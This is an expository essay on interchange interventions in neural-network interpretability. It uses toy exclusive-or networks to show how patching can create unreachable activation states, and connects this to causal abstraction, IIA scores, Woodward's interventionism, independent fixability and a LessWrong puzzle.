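# Interchange interventions and the joint reachability of activation values

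## Interchange interventions and what it means for a state to be reachable

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, overwrites some of its internal values with values recorded while the network processed other inputs, and looks at how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out, rely on these experiments for evidence. The network produced each copied value on some input, but the intervention can combine values from different inputs into a state that no input produces. The experimenter then draws conclusions about the network from its behaviour in that state.

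A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit combines numbers from the layer before by a formula and passes on a single number, called its activation. Training sets the formulas, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary. A large language model has many thousands of activations for every word it reads, but the logic of the experiment does not depend on size, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show the difficulty.

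### A network with two hidden units

The network receives two bits, a and b. One hidden unit, A, computes "a and b", so its activation is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The other hidden unit, O, computes "a or b", so its activation is 1 if at least one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's task is to output the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when only one of them is 1. This happens exactly when O is 1 and A is 0, so the network can compute the right answer from the hidden units with the formula max(0, O − A), which is called the readout.

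| Input (a, b) | A | O | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To run an interchange intervention on A, the experimenter picks two inputs. The *source* is used only to supply a value for A, and the *base* is the input whose run the experimenter will alter. With (1, 1) as the source, the network computes A = 1, which the experimenter records. With (0, 0) as the base, both hidden units compute 0. Before the readout acts, the experimenter replaces the 0 at A with the recorded 1 and leaves O at 0. The readout then outputs max(0, 0 − 1) = 0.

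The hidden layer now holds A = 1 and O = 0. This is a *mixed state*, which combines copied values with whatever remains of the base run. No input produces this state in ordinary operation, because A = 1 requires both bits to be 1 and O = 0 requires both to be 0. Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 ordered pairs, including four in which the base and source are the same and the intervention changes nothing. The order matters because copying A in the other direction, from (0, 0) into (1, 1), gives A = 0 and O = 1, which the input (0, 1) also produces. Only one of the 16 pairs leads to the impossible state, since a copied value of A = 1 requires the source (1, 1) and an O that stays at 0 requires the base (0, 0).

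In multi-source patching, the experimenter uses several sources at once and gives each variable a value from a different one. Suppose the base is (0, 1), A comes from (1, 1) and O comes from (0, 0). The result is again A = 1 with O = 0, but this time neither value comes from the base run. Of the 64 ways to choose a base and two sources, four produce this state, one for each base.

### The formal definition

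Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the operation for causal models in general, which lets them apply it to networks and to hand-written algorithms alike. A causal model M consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and of one mechanism per variable: a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. A network fits this description if one takes its inputs, units and outputs as the variables. Write Solve(M; s) for the complete list of values that the variables take when the input is s, and Proj(X, v) for the part of a list v that concerns the variables in X. Let s₁, …, sₖ be sources, and let X₁, …, Xₖ be sets of variables that do not overlap and contain no inputs. Then

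IntInv(M, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩) = ⋃ⱼ Proj(Xⱼ, Solve(M; sⱼ)), for j = 1, …, k.

The experimenter runs the model on each source sⱼ, keeps the values of Xⱼ from that run, and combines the kept values. The result is a "hard" intervention, which holds the chosen variables at these constants whatever their own mechanisms would compute. The base b does not appear in the formula; the experimenter supplies it afterwards to compute Solve(M; b ∘ i), the values that follow when the input is b and the intervention i is in force. For the example above, IntInv(M, ⟨(1, 1)⟩, ⟨{A}⟩) is {A = 1}, and Solve(M; (0, 0) ∘ {A = 1}) contains A = 1, O = 0 and an output of 0.

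A *recursive* interchange intervention takes its values from source runs that are themselves under intervention. Depth 0 is the ordinary case. Given interchange interventions i₁, …, iₖ of depth m, the intervention of depth m + 1 is

RecIntInvₘ₊₁(M, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩, ⟨i₁, …, iₖ⟩) = ⋃ⱼ Proj(Xⱼ, Solve(M; sⱼ ∘ iⱼ)).

The only change is that iⱼ is applied while the model processes sⱼ. Geiger and colleagues show that path patching, which tests one connection between units instead of a whole unit, is a recursive intervention of this sort. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another extension, the distributed interchange intervention, which expresses a layer in new coordinates before copying any values.

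Researchers often call all of this activation patching. The 2025 paper points out that the name has also been used for setting activations to zero and for applying arbitrary transformations to them, and proposes to keep "interchange intervention" for copying values that the model takes on other inputs. The narrower term matters here because it guarantees that each copied value is one the model produces on some input.

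### Separately, jointly and fully reachable

The *allowed inputs* are the inputs that count for the purpose at hand. Several values are *separately reachable* if each occurs on some allowed input, not necessarily the same one. They are *jointly reachable* if a single allowed input produces all of them. In the example, 0 and 1 are both reachable for A and both reachable for O, so all four pairs of values are separately reachable. Every pair except A = 1 with O = 0 is also jointly reachable.

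A whole layer's state is *fully reachable* if one allowed input produces exactly that state. With only two hidden units, A and O make up the entire layer, so joint and full reachability are the same. They can differ when the layer has other units. Suppose a third hidden unit, C, copies the bit a, and the experimenter transfers both A and O from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 0). The transferred values, A = 1 and O = 1, are jointly reachable because they come from the same run. But C keeps its base value of 0, and no input produces A = 1, O = 1 and C = 0, since A = 1 requires a = 1, which makes C = 1.

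An ordinary interchange intervention guarantees only separate reachability. Copying the entire layer from one source guarantees full reachability, but in a simple layered network this makes the rest of the run, including the output, identical to the source's own run. Similarly, if a mixed state happens to be fully reachable, the later layers compute what they would on the input that produces that state, so the experimenter could have obtained the same output by feeding that input to the network. Only states that are not fully reachable can show behavior in the later layers that ordinary runs do not show.

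All three properties depend on the allowed inputs. If we remove (0, 0) from the list, O is 1 on every remaining input, so O = 0 is no longer reachable even by itself, and no interchange intervention can combine it with A = 1. Adding inputs can make an unreachable combination reachable, although no pair of bits gives A = 1 with O = 0. For a language model, the allowed inputs might be the few thousand sentences of a task dataset or every prompt that fits in the context window. A state that is unreachable with the first set may be reachable with the second.

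Most activation states are unreachable even when any prompt is allowed. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt could produce the states created by steering, a technique that adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Because the set of prompts is countable, the states that prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and the researchers call everything between those points a hole. They prove, under mild assumptions about the model's formulas and its random initial weights, that a steered activation falls into a hole with probability one.

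Their theorem concerns steering, whereas in patching each copied value comes from a prompt. But the proof relies on an earlier result that also applies to patching, that with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same activation vector. If an experimenter copies a complete vector from a source prompt's run into a base prompt's run, only the source prompt could have produced that vector, while usually only the base prompt could have produced the vectors around it. Outside of special cases, then, no prompt produces the whole layer. Patching in a language model will therefore hardly ever create a state that is exactly and fully reachable. An unreachable state may still lie very close to a reachable one, so the size of the gap is a separate question, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

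### From matching outputs to causal abstraction

To interpret the output of an intervention, the investigator compares it with the prediction of a *high-level model*, which is a causal model of the simple algorithm they suspect the network implements. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then adds the two results. The algorithm's partial sum is 4 on the base input (1, 3, 5) and 9 on the source input (4, 5, 6), so copying the partial sum from source to base changes the algorithm's answer to 9 + 5 = 14. The investigator then picks the hidden units that might hold the partial sum, copies their activations between the same two inputs, and checks whether the network also outputs 14. One match is some evidence that those units play the role of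 the partial sum, and the investigator concludes that they do if the network and the algorithm match on all bases and sources.

In that algorithm, the swap creates a state that a real input also produces, because the input (4, 5, 5) has a partial sum of 9 and a third number of 5. In the exclusive-or network, however, a swap can create a state that no input produces. If the high-level model is the algorithm that computes A and O and then answers "O and not A", copying A from (1, 1) into (0, 0) puts the algorithm into an impossible state too. The algorithm still gives a definite answer, since "O and not A" is false when O is false, and that answer is the prediction for the network.

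When interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the algorithm always have matching effects, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues express this as an equation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, τ a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and ω the corresponding translation of interventions. For every intervention i to which ω applies,

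τ(Solve(L; i)) = Solve(H; ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

Whether a network implements an algorithm can depend on which interventions the translation ω covers. The 2025 paper builds ω one high-level variable at a time. A setting of the units that stand for a variable has a translation only if some input produces that setting, and the translation is the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. An arbitrary activation such as A = 0.37 is therefore out of scope. A = 1 with O = 0 is in scope even if no single input produces both values, because the condition applies to each variable separately. As a result, a network can fail to implement an algorithm because of what it does in a state that it never enters on any input.

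In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call this version of the relation *interchange abstraction*. Constructive abstraction, in their stricter sense, requires agreement under any values that one might set. They show that interchange abstraction requires this only for states whose parts each come from some input of their own. They call it the weaker notion, and remark that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that actually arise from the model. Their definition does not go further and require that the parts arise together.

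The mathematics does not require the line to be drawn there. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that Beckers and Halpern defined abstraction in 2019 relative to sets of "allowed interventions", partly because some interventions on the detailed model have no counterpart in the simple one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs. The relation holds if the network and the algorithm agree on every pair in the dataset. Under that definition, a dataset without the pair with base (0, 0) and source (1, 1) never puts the exclusive-or network into its impossible state. Removing one pair can therefore change the claim "this algorithm is a causal abstraction of this network" from false to true.

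Perfect agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers report a score. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of tested interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For one source and n inputs, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, compute it as

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ 1{H(b, s) = κ(L(b, s))},

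where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of a base b and a source s. L(b, s) is the network's output on b with the chosen units copied from s, H(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms (for a classifier, by picking the class with the highest score), and 1{…} counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not. With many inputs the n² pairs are too numerous, and experimenters draw a random sample. The later and more general definition replaces the plain average with an expectation over any probability distribution on interventions. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

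The 2022 paper contains a small case in which the two measures disagree. A linear network with two hidden units computes "p and q" correctly on all four inputs. The algorithm has one variable for p and one for q, each paired with one hidden unit, which makes 32 single-source interventions. The network gives the predicted output in 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25%. With the published weights, each hidden unit takes a different value on each of the four inputs, so any swap between different inputs produces a state that no input produces. All six failures are among these 24 swaps. Geiger and colleagues note the unreachable state when describing one of the six. They then train the network for one step on that intervention, after which the IIA is 100% and the network still answers all four inputs correctly.

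Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, describe IIA as the criterion that current methods for locating an algorithm's variables directly optimise. They also observe that the only part of the high-level model IIA uses is its output under the intervention. IIA also does not depend on the state the network passed through to reach its own output, so a match counts the same whether or not any input produces that state.

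### Two readouts that differ in one state

A second network has the same two hidden units, but its readout is |O − A| instead of max(0, O − A). The two networks give the same answers on all four inputs.

| Hidden state | Inputs that produce it | max(0, O − A) | \|O − A\| | "O and not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, O = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, O = 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, O = 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
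| A = 1, O = 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks agree on every input and in every hidden state that an input produces, but interchange interventions on A distinguish them. The first network matches the algorithm "O and not A" on all 16 pairs. The second matches on 15 and fails when A comes from (1, 1) and the base is (0, 0), for an IIA of 93.75%. Interventions on O, or on A and O from two sources, give the same percentage. A test that requires perfect agreement accepts the algorithm for the first network and rejects it for the second.

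The results reverse with a different algorithm. "Exactly one of A and O is true" also computes exclusive-or from A and O, but it outputs 1 in the impossible state, so it fits the second network perfectly and fails for the first. The test therefore assigns each network a different algorithm, based on a state that neither the networks nor the algorithms ever reach without intervention.

The score depends on how often the experimenter's sampling produces that state. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and base and source are drawn independently, a source of (1, 1) is paired with a base of (0, 0) in 0.81% of cases, and the second network scores 99.19% against "O and not A". Few people would treat that score as a rejection of the algorithm. If (0, 0) is not an allowed input, both networks score 100% against both algorithms.

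Since |O − A| = max(0, O − A) + max(0, A − O), and the first term is the readout of the first network, the second network is the first one plus an extra unit, N = max(0, A − O). A is never larger than O on any input, so N is always 0 and deleting it would not change the output on any input. N becomes active when an intervention copies A = 1 into a run where O = 0. A recursive intervention can then record N = 1 in that mixed state and copy it into an ordinary run on (0, 1), where the output becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The copied value is not even separately reachable, because no input makes N equal to 1.

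A defender of the test can reply that N is really there. It has weights, it would respond if A ever exceeded O, and a statement about a mechanism usually covers what would happen under changed conditions as well as what does happen. Causal inference offers a close parallel, since a difference between models that appears only under intervention is still a real difference. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that models which agree on everything observed can still disagree under intervention, and that no number of further observations of the same kind will reveal the disagreement. In one of their experiments, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from images in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of that sort, but after edits to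 a single digit their answers differed from labels based on the digit's shape in 26% of cases.

But an edited image is still a possible input to a network. It lies outside the original data, and a larger set of allowed inputs would include it. By contrast, no choice of a and b produces A = 1 and O = 0, because both units take the same two bits as input. That state occurs only if someone sets the activations directly. Has the test then found a real difference in mechanism between max(0, O − A) and |O − A|, or a difference that never appears when either network runs without intervention?

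## Setting two variables at once: Woodward's condition and the cholesterol example

The two readouts do differ in mechanism according to interventionism, an influential account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Its central idea is that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* repeats Woodward's slogan for part of this account: "no difference in manipulability relations without a causal difference". The two networks respond differently when an experimenter sets A to 1 and O to 0, so by this slogan they differ causally. But this follows only if setting both values together counts as a possible intervention. Woodward later stated a condition that decides such cases.

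### What counts as an intervention

A low barometer reading often comes before a storm without causing it, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Someone who moves the barometer's dial by hand does not change the weather. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses this example to show that the manipulation must be of the right kind. An experimenter who checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match will still find that low readings go with storms. Giving patients a drug can mislead in another way, because taking any pill may help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

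The entry lists four requirements that exclude such cases. For a process I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I must be the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does.
3. Nothing that causes I may affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the pressure does when the experimenter consults it.
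4. I must leave all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Woodward then defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. According to the encyclopedia entry, a separate intervention has to fix each of those other variables. This cuts each one off from its usual causes, which may include X. An experimenter may therefore have to set many variables at once to test whether one variable directly causes another.

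The entry illustrates this with a variable X that affects Y both directly and through a third variable Z, where the two effects cancel. In the simplest case, Z = X and Y = X − Z, so Y is always 0 and changing X alone never changes it. But if one intervention holds Z at 0 and another raises X from 0 to 1, Y rises from 0 to 1, so X is a direct cause of Y. The system never reaches X = 1 with Z = 0 on its own, because Z always equals X. Woodward's definition uses that state to distinguish the direct effect from the indirect one.

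Geneticists use the same procedure when one gene complex backs up another. Suppose the first produces a trait, and the second becomes active and produces the same trait only if the first stops working, so switching off the first alone leaves the trait in place. The geneticist finds out what the first does by holding the second inactive and varying the first. Switching off both puts the organism in a state that its own regulation would normally prevent.

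### Which interventions are possible

In the 2003 book, an intervention is possible if it is logically or conceptually possible for a process to meet the requirements, even if the process is infeasible or incompatible with the laws of physics. The moon's gravity causes the tides, for example, but perhaps nothing could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides directly, since moving the moon might take another massive object whose own gravity would act on the sea. The encyclopedia entry argues that this does not matter, because we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed. But for a variable with the values "lizard", "kitten" and "raven", we have no coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten, so on this view being a raven is not a proper candidate for a cause of being black.

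The entry contrasts this requirement with a simpler conception that it associates with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the simpler conception, the investigator replaces a variable's equation with a constant and calculates the result, without asking whether any process could cause the change. The two conceptions agree for a hidden unit, because overwriting its activation replaces an equation and is also a process that experimenters routinely carry out.

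Logical possibility may be too weak a requirement. Marcellesi, in *Interventionism*, gives the example of regularly taking birth control pills, which does not cause epilepsy. It is still logically possible that someone intervenes on a person's use of the pill and the person's epilepsy then changes, so Woodward's definition, read literally, makes the pill a direct cause of epilepsy. Marcellesi argues that rewording the definition in terms of what *would* happen does not help. Requiring the intervention to happen in a world as similar as possible to ours might work, but it would bring in laws of nature, which interventionism was supposed to do without. He also rejects using the causal model's own equations to restrict the relevant interventions, because the definition of causation would then be circular, since it would presuppose a causal model.

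The circularity is a problem for defining causation, but it is much less of a problem for studying a trained network, because the experimenter already has every formula. To find the effect of A = 1 with O = 0, the experimenter runs the unchanged readout on those values. Other logically possible readouts that would give a different answer are irrelevant.

### Independent fixability

In his later work on mental causation, Woodward asked which variables can appear together in a causal model. His answer is a condition called *independent fixability*, which Baumgartner takes from Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011). Variables meet this condition if independent interventions can set them to any combination of the values that each can have individually. If the variables V₁, …, Vₙ have the ranges R₁, …, Rₙ, every combination in R₁ × … × Rₙ must be possible.

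A combination of values is impossible in this sense only if it is ruled out by how the variables are defined, by logic or mathematics, by one thing being part of another, or by some other metaphysical necessity. An ordinary causal link doesn't make a combination impossible, so two variables can satisfy the condition even if one always takes a certain value because the other causes it to.

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, derives a closely related condition from the definition of direct cause. Testing whether X directly causes Y requires changing X while holding every variable except X and Y fixed. To run this test on every pair of variables in a model, we must be able to set every proper subset of the model's variables to every combination of values. A proper subset leaves out at least one variable, which remains free to respond as the effect. Weslake adds that variables can be causally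 related only if they have no necessary connection.

Cholesterol is the standard example of a failure. In Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, researchers believe that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. Unknown to them, there are two sorts of cholesterol: LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is by definition the two together. The numbers are invented:

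| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

HDL and LDL each have two values and the total has three, which makes 12 combinations, but only the four in the table are possible. No drug or diet could give someone high HDL, high LDL and a low total. Cutting a causal link would not help either, because HDL and LDL are parts of the total rather than causes of it.

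The definition also makes interventions on the total ambiguous. A treatment could set it to medium through high HDL and low LDL, which gives a 10% risk of heart disease, or through low HDL and high LDL, which gives an 80% risk. The overall risk is 48.4% in the example's population, where 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Setting the total to medium can therefore make patients much better or much worse off. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial would produce one of these results without showing that it depended on how the treatment changed the total. They then alter the example so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk, which removes the ambiguity.

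For variables without such a definitional link, Spirtes and Scheines make the generous assumption that an experimenter can impose any combination of values, even one that has zero probability in the population, provided the imposed values are independent of each other. On that assumption, a combination should not be excluded just because it never occurs.

### Baumgartner's objection

Independent fixability became important in a dispute about whether mental states can cause physical events. Many philosophers hold that a decision is distinct from a brain state but *supervenes* on it, meaning that the decision cannot change unless the brain state changes too. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner argued that under Woodward's 2003 definitions such a decision could never cause the action that follows.

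An intervention on the decision with respect to the action must be independent of every cause of the action that lies on a path that does not go through the decision. The brain state is such a cause. But the decision cannot change unless the brain state changes too, so no intervention on the decision is possible, and the decision is not a cause of the action. Leaving the brain state out of the model does not change this result, because the definition of an intervention also covers causes outside the model.

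Woodward replied that the argument depends on holding the wrong variables fixed. Decision, brain state and action together violate independent fixability, and so do HDL, LDL and total cholesterol. No one would test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change it while keeping HDL and LDL constant. He therefore revised his definitions so that an intervention on X may also change variables related to X by definition or supervenience, and a test of X's effect need not hold those variables fixed.

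Baumgartner rejects the comparison because total cholesterol is nothing more than its two components and so cannot compete with them as a cause, whereas the philosophers he has in mind think a decision is something more than the brain state. He also shows that under the revised definitions, a world in which the decision helps to cause the action and one in which only the brain state does give the same results in every possible experiment. Telling them apart would require changing the decision while keeping the brain state fixed, which is impossible. The revised theory still counts the decision as a cause, and Baumgartner concludes that it does so without evidence. Woodward's answer, as Baumgartner reports it, is that if no possible manipulation separates the two descriptions, they describe the same causal structure.

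The dispute concerns cases where a necessary connection rules out the decisive experiment. With max(0, O − A) and |O − A|, that experiment takes one line of code, so the two readouts can differ causally even if Baumgartner is right about decisions.

### What the condition permits in a network

The hidden units A and O are related in the same way as the barometer and the storm. A and O both depend on a common cause, the two input bits, and neither is defined in terms of the other. An intervention on A cuts A off from the bits, just as moving the dial cuts the reading off from the pressure. The experimenter can set the units to all four combinations of 0 and 1, so the pair satisfies independent fixability. Woodward's condition therefore permits A = 1 with O = 0, although no input produces that combination.

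The requirements for an intervention can make an unreachable state unavoidable. When the experimenter copies A = 1 into the run on (0, 0), O must keep its value of 0 under the fourth requirement, because O is another cause of the output. If the experimenter used only pairs of inputs that lead to reachable states, they would copy A = 1 only into runs where O is already 1. The copied value would then depend on O, which violates the 2003 definition's requirement that an intervention be statistically independent of other causes of the effect.

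An intervention can set A = 1 and O = 0 in the network, even though "a and b" cannot be true while "a or b" is false. The combination would be a contradiction if A were by definition the truth value of "a and b", but the hidden unit is a place in memory that holds a number. The formula "a and b" normally determines that number, and an intervention suspends the formula. Whether the high-level algorithm also allows the combination depends on what the investigator means by the variables. It does if they are stored results. If they are the truth values themselves, Woodward's condition rules the combination out, and a swap that makes sense in the network has no coherent counterpart in the algorithm.

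The same distinction applies to a language model's output probabilities, which add up to 1. The model might give one word a probability of 0.9 after one prompt and another word a probability of 0.8 after a second prompt. An experimenter can write both numbers into a single run, but they can't both be probabilities of the next word, because they add up to more than 1.

Cartwright (2001) denies that every causal system allows this kind of separate control, where each effect can take any value in its range whatever values the other effects take. Whether or not economies and organisms allow it, networks do, because a network computes each unit in a layer with a separate formula, and software can overwrite one result without changing the others in that layer.

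### What the condition forbids in a network

Independent fixability fails when a model includes both the units and a variable defined from them. Let T = A + O. On every input, T equals the number of input bits that are 1, so it is a natural variable for a high-level algorithm. But A, O and T cannot all vary independently, for the same reason that HDL, LDL and total cholesterol cannot. Even A and T alone cannot vary independently, because A = 1 with T = 0 would require O to be −1, which is outside its range.

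Setting T to 1 is also ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium. It could mean A = 0 and O = 1, or A = 1 and O = 0. The readout max(0, O − A) gives different outputs in the two cases, while |O − A| gives the same one. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, counts a higher-level variable as a cause only if all, or almost all, of the ways to realise a given value have the same effect. By that standard, T causes the output of the second network but not of the first. If we count only states that some input produces as ways to realise T = 1, the ambiguity disappears and T causes the output of both networks.

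Researchers often look for a variable in a *subspace* of a layer, a set of directions that may each involve many units, and two such variables can overlap. Suppose one variable is the pair of activations (h₁, h₂) and the other is (h₂, h₃). Copying (1, 0) into the first requires h₂ = 0, and copying (1, 0) into the second requires h₂ = 1, so no activation can satisfy both. If activations can be any real numbers, the components of a layer in two subspaces can be set independently exactly when the subspaces share no direction. The directions do not have to be at right angles. For instance, h₁ and h₁ + h₂ can take the values 1 and 0 if h₂ is −1. If h₂ comes from a unit that never outputs negative numbers, though, that combination is unreachable.

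The consequence of violating the condition depends on the version of Woodward's theory. Baumgartner finds in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that, under the 2003 definition, "X causes Y" is false if the required settings are impossible. Under the version in Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), the same claim is ill-defined. The formal definition of an interchange intervention is closer to the later version because it requires that the sets of copied variables not overlap, and so doesn't cover cases where they do.

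Satisfying the condition means only that the settings are possible, not that a causal claim has to be tested in all of them. Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires a change in Y at *some* setting of the other variables, and A meets this requirement in both networks within the reachable states. With O held at 1, raising A from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. To establish which of the two readouts a network has, the experimenter also needs the state with A = 1 and O = 0.

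## Two inputs that are always equal: what is lost if only reachable states count

Woodward's condition permits an experimenter to set A = 1 and O = 0, but it doesn't require anyone to care about the result. An investigator who only wants to explain what a network does on its allowed inputs could ignore every state those inputs never produce. A five-variable example in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, shows what is lost by ignoring those states.

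### The puzzle

The post's causal model, M, has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, two intermediate variables, X₃ and X₄, and an output, X₅. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the equations are

X₃ = X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₃.

Of the two inputs, only X₁ affects the output. The influence of X₂ ends at X₄, which no other variable depends on. But the only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

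The high-level model, M\*, is a chain of three variables with Y₂ = Y₁ and Y₃ = Y₂. It would describe M well if Y₁ stood for X₁. The post makes Y₁ stand for X₂ instead, with the translation

τ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = (x₂, x₃, x₅).

Read this way, M\* is the claim that X₂ determines X₃ and X₃ determines the output. The first part is false, because changing X₂ has no effect on X₃.

The test compares the two models on both inputs while intervening on the intermediate variable. Setting Y₂ to 0 or 1 in M\* corresponds to setting X₃ to the same value in M. With two inputs and three options (no intervention, X₃ = 0, X₃ = 1), there are six cases:

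| Input | X₃ | State of M | Translated by τ | State of M\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left alone or set to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | left alone or set to 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last two columns agree in every row, so M\* counts as a causal abstraction of M. Two of the rows involve states that M never reaches without an intervention, such as X₁ = 0 with X₃ = 1. These two rows don't reveal the mistake because they only test the step from X₃ to the output, which is correct in M\*. The mistake is in the step from the inputs to X₃, and no row has different values for X₁ and X₂.

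The post's author believes the general definition in Geiger and colleagues has the same problem. That definition takes the translation of interventions, ω, as given, and the post's ω covers only interventions on X₃. If ω also covered setting X₂ to 1 while X₁ stays at 0, the required equation would fail.

### Taking the two values from different runs

The input (0, 0) gives X₁ the value 0, and (1, 1) gives X₂ the value 1. Each value is reachable, but the two are not jointly reachable. If an experimenter sets both at once, M computes X₃ = 0, X₄ = 1 and X₅ = 0, which τ translates as (1, 0, 0). M\*, with Y₁ = 1, gives (1, 1, 1). The opposite combination, which the post uses, gives (0, 1, 1) in M and (0, 0, 0) in M\*. Both combinations use only values that the allowed inputs supply, and both show that X₂ does not drive the output.

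These are not strictly interchange interventions, because the formal definition excludes patching inputs. But X₃ and X₄ hold copies of the inputs, so the experimenter can test a similarly mistaken hypothesis there. Suppose the hypothesis is that the output copies X₄. With (0, 0) as the base, the experimenter copies X₄ from (1, 1). The output stays at 0, although the hypothesis predicts 1. Of the four base-source pairs, the prediction is right only for the two in which base and source are the same, so the IIA is 50%. If the experimenter discards every pair that leads to an unreachable state, only those two pairs remain and the IIA rises to 100%.

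Other mistaken hypotheses would also reach 100%. Four different functions of X₃ and X₄ give the right answer on both allowed inputs:

| The output is | X₃ = 0, X₄ = 0 | X₃ = 1, X₄ = 1 | X₃ = 1, X₄ = 0 | X₃ = 0, X₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ and X₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ or X₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The allowed inputs produce only the first two states, where all four functions agree. The two mixed states together distinguish every function from the others.

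A footnote to the post suggests that uncomfortable readers treat X₁ and X₂ as a single variable whose two values are (0, 0) and (1, 1). This removes both the mistake and the means of detecting it, because "take the first bit" and "take the second bit" are the same function on those two values, so letting Y₁ stand for X₁ is no different from letting it stand for X₂. But X₁ and X₂ are always equal only because the list of inputs includes no case where they differ. They satisfy independent fixability, since nothing in their definitions prevents them from differing.

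### The replies

One commenter took the example to show that abstraction is relative to a set of inputs, and argued that this is true of any causal model. For any list of n inputs, we can build a second model that matches the first on the whole list but differs on one further input. Each input carries an extra number i. The second model ignores i if it is at most n, but adds 1 to every component of its result if i is larger. Any abstraction that holds for the original list then fails when the list grows by one. The author agreed, restated the construction formally, and did not find it surprising. The author wrote that researchers need assumptions that exclude such models, and should think more about which ones.

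Even in early work, interpretability researchers treated abstraction as relative to a set of inputs. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) searched for the largest subset of inputs on which an abstraction held.

But in the commenter's construction, the second model behaves oddly only when i is above n. No allowed input supplies such a value, so combining values from allowed inputs never triggers the behaviour, and patching from separate runs can't expose the mistake. The puzzle is different because allowed inputs supply both of the values needed, just never together, so patching them in from separate runs can expose the mistake.

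A second commenter defended explanations that hold only for a narrow set of inputs. The commenter argued that trained models sometimes rely on mechanisms that work for nearly all inputs but fail on specially constructed ones, and that explaining the typical case is still useful. Such an explanation should state its condition, here x₁ = x₂. The author accepted that M\* predicts correctly under this condition, but denied that this makes it a good explanation of how M produces its answers, even on the two allowed inputs.

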